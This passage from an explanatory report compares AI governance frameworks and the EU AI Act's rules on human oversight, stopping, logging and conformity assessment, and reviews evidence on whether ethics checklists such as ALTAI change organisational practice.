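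ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for how an organisation manages AI. To comply, an organisation needs, among other things, an AI policy, clear responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and a process for correcting faults. It chooses from a list of controls and must justify leaving any out. The controls include monitoring systems in operation and keeping event logs, and the accompanying guidance suggests reviewers with the authority to override decisions. No control specifically covers a stop button. Companies can adopt the standard privately or pay an independent certification body to audit them.

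| Instrument | Oversight | Stopping | Auditing | Voluntary? | Who checks the answers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's assessment and directive | Human makes the final decision at levels III and IV | No general stop control | Peer review from level II; right to audit purchased software | Mandatory for most federal departments | Peer reviewers from level II; the Treasury Board Secretariat oversees compliance |
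| Singapore's Model Framework | Organisation chooses by likelihood and severity of harm | Human takeover or safe shutdown for safety-critical systems | Records that make an audit possible | Voluntary | The organisation |
| AI Verify | Process checks with documents | No test of an actual stop | Technical tests and a report | Voluntary | The organisation, or a tester it hires |
| Singapore's agent framework | Human approval at checkpoints | A way to take agents offline | Monitoring and logs | Voluntary | The organisation |
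| NIST framework | Defined, assessed and documented processes | Supersede, disengage or deactivate | Independent assessors or uninvolved internal experts | Voluntary | The organisation |
| HUDERIA | Possible measure against an identified risk | Possible decision not to build | Consultation and repeated review; no compulsory outside audit | Not binding | Whoever the state or organisation appoints |
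| ISO/IEC 42001 | Controls on responsible use, with guidance on human reviewers | No specific control | Compulsory internal audits | Voluntary, unless a contract requires it | Certification body, if the organisation seeks a certificate |

### Where the differences matter

Scaled duties save effort on harmless systems, but they give organisations a reason to want a low score and make the outcome depend on the scoring method. In the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, a related Canadian insurance tool scored 30 points, three more than the backlog tool, but was rated level I and needed no peer review. The department had used a newer version of the questionnaire, which probably had a higher maximum score, making 30 points a smaller share of the total. ALTAI's fixed questions avoid this problem because they have no threshold to stay under, but answering "no" to them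 has no consequences.

Publishing the answers matters because outsiders can then question them, whereas only the organisation sees its ALTAI results. Anyone can read that the backlog tool couldn't produce reasons for its decisions and that its users had no way to give feedback. The department also wrote that about 10% of claims would change on recalculation and that the model identified unchanged claims with 90% accuracy. If this means that 90% of the claims it labelled "no change" were unchanged, the model did no better than closing claims at random, since about 90% of all claims were unchanged. The figure could mean something else, but an outsider can ask about it.

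Data protection authorities have begun to ask for more specific evidence about human review. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, published its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* in May 2026. In the UK, *Human review*, guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), advises organisations to log when reviewers challenge or override a decision and what they considered. It also suggests testing the review process on a sample of decisions, which could reveal a reviewer who approves everything.

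Checks of a product and checks of an organisation's management can give opposite results for the same company. AI Verify's technical tests might show that a bank's loan model treats two groups of applicants differently, even if the bank handles complaints well. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor might confirm that the bank investigates complaints as its procedures require, without measuring how often the model wrongly refuses a loan. AI Verify also relies on documents to assess human oversight, so a bank with thorough paperwork could do well on both checks even if its loan officer approves every recommendation without reading it.

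## Which of these questions have become legal duties?

Most of ALTAI's questions about control now correspond to duties in the EU AI Act. These duties cover only high-risk systems, and the earliest start to apply in December 2027. Most providers will then check their own compliance, much as they do with ALTAI.

A system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product. Annex III of the Act lists the sensitive uses, which include recruitment, education, credit scoring, public benefits, policing, migration and the courts. Regulated products include medical devices, lifts and toys, and AI in them is high-risk mainly where its failure could endanger someone. A bank's loan software and a supermarket chain's recruitment program are high-risk because of their use, and software that reads X-rays usually is because it is a medical device. An online shop's product recommendations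 are not high-risk. SMIRK, the pedestrian braking system that Borg and colleagues assessed with ALTAI, would also be exempt from most of these duties, because the Act leaves cars to separate vehicle legislation.

| ALTAI question | Closest counterpart in the AI Act | Who has the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Form of oversight | Measures that fit the risk, autonomy and context (Article 14) | Provider and deployer |
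| Training of overseers | Competence, training, authority and support (Article 26) | Deployer |
| Over-reliance | Overseers can stay aware of automation bias (Article 14) | Provider |
| Detecting and responding to harm | Monitoring, reporting and suspending use (Article 26) | Deployer |
| Stop button | Overseers can intervene or halt the system in a safe state (Article 14) | Provider |
| Extra measures for self-learning or autonomous systems | New assessment after a substantial change (Article 43) | Provider |
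| Mechanisms that make audits easier | Automatic logs (Article 12) | Provider and deployer |
| Independent third parties can audit | Access for public authorities (Article 74) | Provider |
| Outside guidance or audits | Outside assessment of some biometric systems and regulated products (Article 43) | Provider |

### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The European Commission's *Article 14* (text as of July 27, 2026) requires providers, in paragraph 1, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them "effectively" while they are in use. The requirement that oversight be effective is the biggest step beyond ALTAI, whose definitions cover only the ability to intervene. However, the Act doesn't define "effectively" or say what share of errors an overseer should catch, so it leaves open how anyone would test whether oversight is effective.

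Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. It covers harm from a system that works as intended, which the NIST outcome on deactivating systems does not. It also covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", defined in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, as use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from predictable human behaviour. If a provider's instructions require a recruiter to read every application, a recruiter who reads only the system's ranking arguably fits this definition, and the provider should have planned for it.

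Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The Act doesn't prescribe any of ALTAI's three forms of oversight, so a human-in-the-loop is not compulsory. The provider can build measures into the system, specify some for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A recruitment software firm might make its program require a written reason before each rejection, or instruct the supermarket chain to have a second recruiter review a sample of rejections.

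The phrase "when technically feasible" applies only to the built-in measures. A provider can't use it to argue that its system needs no effective oversight, because paragraph 1 contains no such exception. But the provider can use it to justify leaving oversight measures to the deployer. The deployer is still free to organise its own staff and resources, so a safeguard that depends on recruiters having enough time may be weak in a busy office.

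Paragraph 4 lists five abilities that the system must give its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- They can understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance.
- They can stay aware of automation bias.
- They can interpret the output correctly.
- They can decide in any situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
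- They can intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The Act is weaker than the checklist on automation bias. ALTAI asks organisations that see a risk of over-reliance whether they have procedures to prevent it, whereas Article 14 requires only that overseers can "remain aware" of the tendency. A provider could argue that a warning in the manual is enough, even if loan officers read it and still approve everything.

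The Act is mostly more specific than ALTAI about stopping a system. ALTAI's "when needed" leaves open who decides that a system should stop, while Article 14 gives the ability to the people assigned to oversee it. The Act also mentions overriding an output, reversing it and halting the system separately, which restores some of the detail that the expert group dropped from its 2019 list. But overseers must be able to intervene "or" interrupt, "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider could argue that its system doesn't need a stop button if staff can already override each decision. The Act also doesn't define a safe state.

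Paragraph 5, the most exact rule, covers remote biometric identification, which means recognising people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing them with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. If a football stadium used cameras to find banned fans, two employees would each have to confirm a match before a steward turned anybody away. The rule doesn't cover a passport gate that compares a traveller with the photo in their own passport, because the gate only verifies a claimed identity.

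The two-person rule has a large exception. It doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the people with the most to lose may have the match checked by only one person. When police search recorded footage, a separate rule still bars them from taking a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output.

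### What the deployer has to do

A provider can design a system for oversight, but the deployer has to carry it out. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Of these, ALTAI's questions cover only training. Authority matters because even a well-trained loan officer can do little if every override needs a manager's approval. Support could reasonably include enough time for each case.

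Companies often offer weak evidence that they meet this duty. In the experience of IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, teams tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. A chart can show who is responsible, but not whether that person understands the system, has time to look at its output or has ever disagreed with it.

The 2026 amendment softened a related duty on training. Providers and deployers of any AI system previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, they now have to take measures to support the development of that literacy. The amendment did not change Article 26, so overseers of high-risk systems will still need training for that role, and a general e-learning course on AI probably won't be enough.

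Deployers must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. The duty to suspend goes further than ALTAI, which asks whether an organisation can stop a system but does not require it to do so. Banks that comply with the governance rules in financial services law are treated as meeting the monitoring duty.

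### Logs, and who may see them

ALTAI's first question under "Auditability" is about mechanisms such as logs. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial changes, monitor the system after its sale, and monitor its everyday operation.

ALTAI mentions logging a system's positive and negative impact, but Article 12 of the Act doesn't require this. For most systems, Article 12 also doesn't expressly require a record of when an overseer disagreed with the output. Remote biometric identification is again the exception. Its logs must show at least when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. An inspector could therefore use the logs to check whether two people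 had confirmed a match, but not how carefully they had examined it.

Deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Providers have the same minimum for the logs they control, and must keep the technical documentation for ten years. Six months is short for some disputes. A job applicant who learns after eight months that the software may have discriminated against them may find that the employer has already deleted the logs. The employer would then have to argue that six months suited the purpose of a recruitment system, and it is not obvious that it does.

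ALTAI's question about independent third parties has changed more, because the Act gives outside access mainly to public bodies. The European Commission's *Article 74* gives market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, full access to a provider's documentation and to its training, validation and testing data, as far as their tasks require. They can obtain source code only if they need it to assess compliance and if tests and checks based on the data and documentation have been exhausted or proved insufficient.

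Under Article 74, a provider can't cite trade secrets to refuse an authority access, a point that ALTAI left vague. The authority must keep what it learns confidential. But the article gives no access to journalists, researchers or an auditor hired by the deployer.

The amendment changed how bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, get information. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's official database of law, they can obtain documents through the market surveillance authority, which must ask the company for them where necessary. They keep any powers they have under other laws to ask companies directly. The amendment also gave new powers to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises certain systems, including many that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The office may order access to these systems and appoint independent auditors to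 help it. This is fairly close to the independent audit in ALTAI, but a public authority has to decide to start one.

People affected by a system can complain to an authority and, for many decisions based on Annex III systems, get an explanation. According to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, companies risk fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover for most types of breach. ALTAI has nothing comparable.

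### Self-assessment inside the law

Before a provider can sell a high-risk system, it must complete a conformity assessment showing that the system meets the Act's requirements, including Articles 12 and 14. For most of the uses in Annex III, the provider does this assessment itself, with no outside inspector.

The European Commission's *Article 43* requires providers in areas 2 to 8 of the eight in Annex III to follow a procedure called internal control, "which does not provide for the involvement of a notified body". A notified body is an outside organisation that a government has approved to carry out assessments. Areas 2 to 8 include critical infrastructure, education, employment, credit, public benefits, policing, migration and the courts. A recruitment software firm can hire an auditor, but the Act doesn't require it to.

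Under internal control, the provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act and examines its own technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements, as Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out. It must also verify that its design process matches that documentation. No outside party has to test whether a loan officer using the system notices its mistakes.

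Biometrics, the first area, is different. A provider that has fully applied harmonised standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, may choose between internal control and a notified body. Otherwise it must use a notified body. Biometric systems therefore get more outside scrutiny until the standards arrive, when providers that fully apply them can choose to check their own systems. For systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a market surveillance authority takes the place of the notified body.

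Some commentary overstates the role of outside bodies. Bauer Group's *Conformity Assessment*, a draft compliance guide, lists critical infrastructure "under certain conditions" and certain law enforcement systems among those that need a third-party assessment. Article 43 contains no such conditions for critical infrastructure. A police face recognition system may need outside assessment, but only because it is biometric. Software that helps police judge the reliability of evidence does not need one. The 2026 amendment confirms this reading. According to its recitals, the list of Annex III systems for notified bodies currently covers only biometric ones.

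For regulated products, the provider follows the procedure in the relevant product law. Medical device law usually requires a notified body to assess software that helps to diagnose disease, so the X-ray system would probably get an outside check. But the amendment clarifies that adding high-risk AI to a product doesn't by itself oblige the manufacturer to use a notified body. If the product law lets manufacturers assess their own products when they follow harmonised standards, they can still do so, provided they also apply standards or specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

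The provider of an Annex III system makes the first judgement on whether the system is high-risk. It can decide that the system is not, for example because the system performs only a narrow procedural task. The Commission proposed to stop requiring providers that claim this exemption to register their systems in an EU database, but according to the law firm Cooley, the Parliament and the Council rejected the idea. Outsiders can therefore at least see that a provider has claimed the exemption.

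Self-assessment under the Act is still worth more than a completed ALTAI, because the provider has to keep evidence for its answers, an authority can demand to see it, and a wrong answer can lead to a fine or the system's removal from the market. How much this matters will depend on how often authorities check. The Commission may extend outside assessment to the other seven areas, after considering how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

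Article 43 also requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, but changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. A bank's loan model could therefore retrain every month within documented limits without a new assessment. This rule is more definite than ALTAI's question about "any" measures for self-learning systems, though the provider proposes the limits.

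### When the duties start

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on July 27, 2026 and postponed them to December 2, 2027 for Annex III uses and August 2, 2028 for regulated products. Lawmakers delayed the duties because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. The regulation didn't change the wording of Articles 12, 14 and 26.

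The delay matters because the Act mostly exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. The exemption applies to a type and model, so a firm that lawfully sells one copy of its recruitment program in November 2027 can keep selling the same program to new customers after the duties begin. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, warned in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) that such a hiring system "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely". Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, said the timetable rewards companies for selling their riskiest systems early.

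The size of this gap depends on what counts as a significant change. Software firms update their products often, and a company that replaces the model behind its rankings would struggle to argue that the design is unchanged. But a firm that wants to keep its exemption has a reason to avoid improvements, including better tools for overseers.

Systems intended for public authorities keep the exemption only temporarily and must comply by August 2, 2030. That date appears in the paragraph on systems already on the market, so a benefits office that buys a newly launched high-risk system in 2028 should expect it to comply from the start. Cooley, however, presents the date as a general deadline for systems intended for public authorities.

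### The standards that are still missing

An engineer can't work out what to build from the phrases "effectively overseen" and "safe state" alone, so much depends on harmonised standards. If a provider follows one that the EU has cited in its Official Journal, the system is presumed to comply with the law, and an authority that disagrees has to prove otherwise. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC draft these standards at the European Commission's request.

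According to ISS, the Serbian standards institute, an earlier version of Part 1 of the "AI trustworthiness framework" covered logging, transparency and human oversight together. The committee has since split that version. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft known as prEN 18229-1, covers only logging and went to national standards bodies for comment in May 2026. It deals with how to choose which events to log, how to store and protect the records, and what to record for biometric identification.

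Human oversight moved to Part 3, prEN 18229-3. Part 3's title still included transparency in March 2026, according to ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), but the later draft covers only oversight. The British standards body released the draft on July 30, and its German counterpart, DIN, released it on August 7 and accepted comments until October 7, 2026.

The contents of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) suggest that the draft addresses several problems that both ALTAI and Article 14 leave open. It has sections on how quickly a person must react, what to do when nobody can intervene in real time, and overseers with too much to watch. Another section covers testing for automation bias, whereas Article 14 mentions only awareness of it. The draft has separate functional requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and for moving to a safe state. It also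 groups oversight by whether the person acts continuously, after an alert, or in a later review. A later review can find a pattern of wrongful loan refusals, but too late to help an applicant who has already lost a house because of one.

Both drafts can still change. CEN and CENELEC have to work through the comments and approve final versions, and the Commission then has to check them against the Act before it cites them. Until the Commission cites them, providers may use the drafts as a guide but get no presumption of compliance from them.

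### The older rule on automated decisions

One legal rule about human involvement has applied since 2018. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

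Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives companies a reason to add a person to the process. In guidelines from 2018, European data protection authorities warned that token human involvement doesn't count, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU Court of Justice considered a related way around the rule in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it described its method in general terms but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied scores and the lenders made the decisions.

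The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. According to the German court that had referred the case, a poor score almost always led to refusal. The judges also noted that, under SCHUFA's argument, the agency would have owed the applicant no explanation because it hadn't made the decision, and the lender couldn't have given one because it didn't know how the score worked.

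The court looked at how much influence the score had in practice, not only whether a person was involved. On that approach, a bank whose loan officer never changes a recommendation would need other evidence that the officer is making the decisions. The court didn't specify how often a lender must depart from a score before its own judgement counts. The GDPR may also change, since amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025 were still under negotiation in July 2026.

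## Do checklists change what organisations do?

Few researchers have measured whether AI ethics checklists change anything. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of how people in industry try to build AI responsibly. Most relied on interviews, and only two included controlled experiments. So there is plenty of evidence about what staff think of checklists and similar tools, but almost none comparing teams that used one with similar teams that didn't.

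Companies seem to use these tools more than they used to. Deng and colleagues found that researchers in early studies often had to introduce practitioners to the tools, whereas many participants in recent studies already used them at work. Some companies have turned voluntary guidelines into compulsory checklists and internal audits. But more than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies give responsible AI work lower priority than developing and launching products. A team that has to complete a checklist but gets no time to act on it may do little more than fill it in.

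### How a checklist can help, and how it can fail

The simplest checklist is a memory aid. A pilot who has prepared a plane for take-off a thousand times can still forget a step, and reading out a list helps catch the mistake. This works when people already know the right steps. For example, a hospital may know that everyone who uses its X-ray software needs training but forget to train the night shift, and a checklist could remind it.

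A checklist can also prompt discussion. Structural engineers use some checklists to confirm that the right people have met and discussed the risks, many of which nobody could have listed in advance. AI teams are often in that position, because no agreed series of steps makes a loan model fair. The team's answers can also serve as a record for someone else to inspect. Staff who want to object can point to the list. It is easier for a junior engineer to say "we haven't done item 12" than to tell a manager that the launch should wait.

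Each of these benefits is easy to lose. People tick boxes from habit, or fill in the list after the important decisions, when the answers can only describe what the team has already built. The list may have no owner or no readers, and answering "no" may have no consequences. As Radclyffe and colleagues pointed out, a company that skips the recommended assessment of fundamental rights, or does badly on it, gets much the same ALTAI result as one that does well.

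### What people write when they have to answer

The largest collection of completed checklists comes from academia. Researchers who submit papers to EMNLP, a leading conference on language technology, must fill in a checklist on responsible research. They can answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable", and should cite the relevant section of their paper for a "yes" and usually explain a "no". In 2025 the organisers published the answers for accepted papers. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed the checklists for 3,214 papers.

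One checklist question is whether the authors discussed any potential risks of their work. By Jinnath and Zhao's count, 53% of authors in the main part of the conference dismissed this question. They mention only 223 "no" answers, so many of the others presumably ticked "not applicable". That is sometimes fair, for example when a paper is about medieval spelling and carries few risks. But some of the authors who answered "yes" pointed to a section that covered only technical limitations.

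Of 2,074 "no" answers that needed an explanation, 44.9% had one of ten words or fewer, or none at all. Length is a rough measure of quality, since a short explanation such as "we used only public data" may be complete. Contradictory answers are harder to excuse. In 281 papers (15.5% of the main track), authors answered "no" to a general question and then "yes" to a question that made sense only after a "yes". For example, they denied using any datasets or software and then confirmed that they had documented them. (The paper's abstract puts the share of contradictory checklists at 6%.) These contradictions occur partly because the form allows them.

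Authors may also have a reason to answer "yes". Jinnath and Zhao discuss a 2023 study by Magnusson and colleagues of 10,405 submissions that used an earlier checklist. It found that papers with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted. The answers may not have caused the acceptances, since careful researchers probably have more to say "yes" to, but authors who know about the pattern may still be tempted to tick "yes". Some authors in the study gave the same answer to every item.

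The figures cover academics, not companies, and without a comparison group that had no checklist, they can't show whether the checklist improved anyone's research. But as far as Jinnath and Zhao know, the academics knew their answers would be made public. ALTAI users can keep theirs private, so there is little reason to expect them to take more care. Jinnath and Zhao recommend a minimum word count for explanations. This would prevent empty boxes, but people could still easily write fifteen words without explaining anything.

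### What practitioners say would make a checklist fail

For *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) designed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. They interviewed 14 people and then ran 27 workshops, in which participants marked items that would be easy or difficult for their team and suggested changes. The finished checklist covers a project from the first idea to the system's use after launch.

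Fairness work at these companies had depended on individuals who cared about it. One participant described being the "annoying squeaky wheel", and others worried that speaking up would damage their careers. Participants hoped that an official list would make objections routine, as had happened with accessibility for disabled users. One participant said teams used to launch products despite accessibility problems, but would hold a product back once checks were established.

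The participants also said the checklist would fail if it didn't fit the way a team already worked, if managers kept rewarding only speed, or if people thought that completing it guaranteed a fair product. One participant remembered colleagues making the same mistake with security, when they completed a compliance checklist and wrongly assumed they were safe. Another warned that teams would game any item with a numerical target.

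Madaio and colleagues left out fixed thresholds and used words such as "scrutinize" to start a discussion. Teams can game a threshold, but an outsider can at least check whether they met it. It is much harder to show that a team failed to scrutinise something. Checklist designers may have to choose between a checklist that encourages honest discussion and one that somebody else can enforce.

Several participants expected trouble monitoring fairness after launch, even on teams that assessed it beforehand. Their companies tracked revenue, speed and user numbers in live products, but not fairness. This is worrying because ALTAI's question about detecting harm depends on someone watching the system in use. It also suggests that a company can have the technical means to monitor a product and still not measure how fairly it treats the people it affects.

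The study was about designing a checklist, so it doesn't show whether teams that use one build fairer systems. Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024) followed it up in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* by asking 13 practitioners from seven organisations how they would adapt the list to their own projects. Adapting it could help a team agree on what it meant by fairness. But it also took planning and persuasion that employers tended not to recognise as work, and it wasn't clear who should be in charge. Deng and colleagues treat the follow-up as a sign that practitioners now build checklists into their routines, but it is weak evidence for that because only four of the 13 had used an AI ethics checklist before.

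### An experiment with a code of ethics

The closest study to a direct test looked at a code of ethics, which states principles instead of asking questions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short dilemmas, most based on real cases. One was whether to take data home on a personal hard drive to continue work there. The researchers told everyone to imagine joining a fictional company as a lead developer. About half heard only that strong ethical standards were the backbone of its culture. The others heard that the backbone was the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional body for computing, and saw a short version of the code.

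The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, for students or professionals. The result held when the researchers left out students who had barely looked at the page with the code.

However, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. In one dilemma about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose the first option, against 50% of those who didn't, yet even that gap was not statistically significant. The mention of ethical standards may also have influenced the group that didn't see the code. And a checklist might do better than a code, because it raises a specific question about a specific system when someone has to decide. Still, the experiment casts doubt on the idea that people will choose differently just because they are given a good document.

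News stories may work better. One dilemma resembled "Dieselgate", in which Volkswagen programmed cars to pollute less when they detected an emissions test. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal would write such software, and the other students were significantly more willing to. The researchers didn't decide who knew about Dieselgate, so the students who did may simply have been more interested in ethics. Similarly, in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), practitioners who had shown little interest in responsible AI reflected on vivid stories about AI harms but only skimmed the plainer ones used for comparison. Afterwards, some reported discussing the risks with colleagues, while others had changed nothing. A checklist might therefore have more effect if an item about over-reliance came with the story of a radiologist who accepted a wrong report.

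### What happened when teams tried ALTAI

Published trials of ALTAI, such as the one on the SMIRK braking system, mostly describe a team completing the list rather than what it changed afterwards. Gavornik, Podroužek and colleagues had more experience than most, as they had led assessments for several AI teams, including one that worked on face recognition. In *Utilising the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2022), they still wanted to keep ALTAI at the centre of the process because its questions could make teams more aware of ethical risks.

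The recommendations were less useful. A team that answers badly on fairness may get the advice to "establish mechanisms to ensure fairness", which largely restates the problem it has just reported. Gavornik and colleagues therefore added three steps, in which teams work out who the system affects, trace where its data comes from and goes, and rate each risk by likelihood and impact before choosing a response. For the face recognition system, they rated over-reliance by operators at four out of five for likelihood and three for impact. The responses were training on difficult cases and guidelines on how accurate the system is in each use.

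This is much closer to something a team could put into practice immediately. But Gavornik and colleagues argued for their method without testing it, and they don't report whether the operators relied on the system any less.

Sometimes the online tool gives no advice. In 2025, *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0* used it to assess an AI system for industry. The system scored lower on human agency and oversight than on most other requirements, but the tool gave no recommendations for improving it. A low score might still start a discussion, but a team would have to work out what was wrong itself.

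Other researchers have tried to change the form of the answers. Dignum, Nieves and colleagues (2021), in *An abbreviated assessment list*, cut ALTAI down to 15 questions, most of which offer three levels of compliance. On the general scale, the top level requires the organisation to be able to provide evidence if necessary, and the middle level is for organisations that have done only part of what the question asks. One question is whether people can get the same service without the AI system, which matters if the system has to be stopped. Dignum and colleagues wrote that their list reflects an organisation's understanding and concern, and does not fully measure the system's quality or prove that it complies with the law.

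*E-LENS* (Zhou and Chen, 2025) goes further and borrows the "assurance case" from safety engineering. The developer makes a claim about the system, supports it with an argument and evidence, and has experts or regulators check them. For example, a recruitment software firm would have to show that recruiters can overrule its rankings. This takes far more work than ticking a box, and would probably be excessive for a program that recommends films.

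### The lesson from surgery

Surgical checklists are the best-studied comparison, because hospitals perform many operations and can count deaths and complications. The World Health Organization's list has 19 items, divided among three stages: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating theatre. Some items remind staff to check things, such as whether the patient has had antibiotics, and others require staff to talk to each other, for example by having everyone in the room introduce themselves.

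*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared 3,733 patients treated before eight hospitals in eight countries introduced the checklist with 3,955 treated afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11% to 7%. If the checklist caused these reductions, it saved lives at very low cost.

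*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) reported a much larger study. It compared surgical outcomes in the three months before and the three months after 101 hospitals adopted a checklist, covering more than 200,000 procedures. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant.

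The most likely explanation is that hospitals used the lists differently. The hospitals in the 2009 study had local teams to introduce the list and train staff. The Ontario government made hospitals publish how often they used theirs, and they reported using it in nearly every operation. In an editorial published with the Ontario study, the surgeon Lucian Leape suspected that many teams had not really used the checklist. If so, the study measured the effect of making hospitals report checklist use rather than the effect of using a checklist.

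But the two studies also differ in ways unrelated to box-ticking. Half of the hospitals in the 2009 study were in poorer countries, and deaths were about twice as common at the start as in Ontario, so there was more room for improvement. Neither study had a comparison group without the checklist. In the smaller 2009 study, staff knew that researchers were watching, which alone may have made them more careful. The Ontario figures are compatible with a worthwhile reduction of up to about 20% in the odds of death, but they make it unlikely that a checklist nearly halves deaths wherever a government requires one.

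Other research on medical checklists supports the explanation about use. Madaio and colleagues cite a review by Borchard and colleagues, which found that surgical checklists were used more, and worked better, when the staff concerned had helped to design and introduce them. Nurses also felt more able to raise concerns, and surgeons were more likely to listen. In aviation, after several crashes in the 1980s in which crews had misused checklists, researchers found that pilots skipped or combined items that seemed to repeat other checks. Aircraft manufacturers had often written the lists, and airlines seldom adapted them to their own procedures. ALTAI is also a general list with many overlapping questions, so its users may skip or combine items too.

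It is harder for a checklist to improve practice in AI development than in surgery. A surgical team uses the same short list several times a day, for steps it already knows, and finds out within weeks whether the patient recovered. An AI team might answer ALTAI's more than one hundred questions once for a whole project. If its recruitment program wrongly rejects a good applicant, the team will probably never hear about it. Reports that everybody has completed the list would therefore be even weaker evidence of its effect than they were in Ontario, and an AI company has no equivalent of the death rate that could show the list wasn't working.

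### Is it ethics washing?

Ethics washing means claiming to be committed to ethics without doing anything substantial about it. A company that advertises its completed ALTAI but has never tried its AI system's stop button would be a clear case. A more serious charge against checklists in general is that they can make things worse by reassuring the public, delaying laws, and giving companies a defence when something goes wrong.

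The last of these has a precedent. Deng and colleagues describe research by the sociologist Lauren Edelman on how American employers responded to anti-discrimination law. The law was vague about what employers had to do, so they set up policies and procedures. Courts came to accept these as evidence that an employer had taken care, even where its treatment of workers had hardly changed. Deng and colleagues think something similar may already be happening with AI. A bank could show a court its completed checklist, training records and ethics committee minutes, while its loan officers approve whatever the system recommends.

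Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher and member of the EU's expert group, argued that companies encourage debates about ethics to gain time and to prevent or delay effective regulation. He made this argument in *Ethics washing made in Europe*, published in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019, when the group's Guidelines came out. He had worked on "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as lethal autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. By his account, members from industry objected, and the final text contained only "critical concerns". He also considered "trustworthy AI" a marketing story because, in his view, only people can be trustworthy. Yet he thought the Guidelines were the best in the world on the subject.

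Defenders of ALTAI can reply that binding law followed quickly. Ursula von der Leyen promised AI legislation in July 2019, before she took office as president of the European Commission, and the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nine months after the final ALTAI. According to Gavornik and colleagues, the Commission's impact assessment for the Act treated ALTAI as a minimum state of the art on the way to conformity assessment. Most of the list's questions about control now have a counterpart in the Act. The Act also restored one of Metzinger's red lines by banning certain kinds of social scoring, but not the other, because it doesn't apply to military systems.

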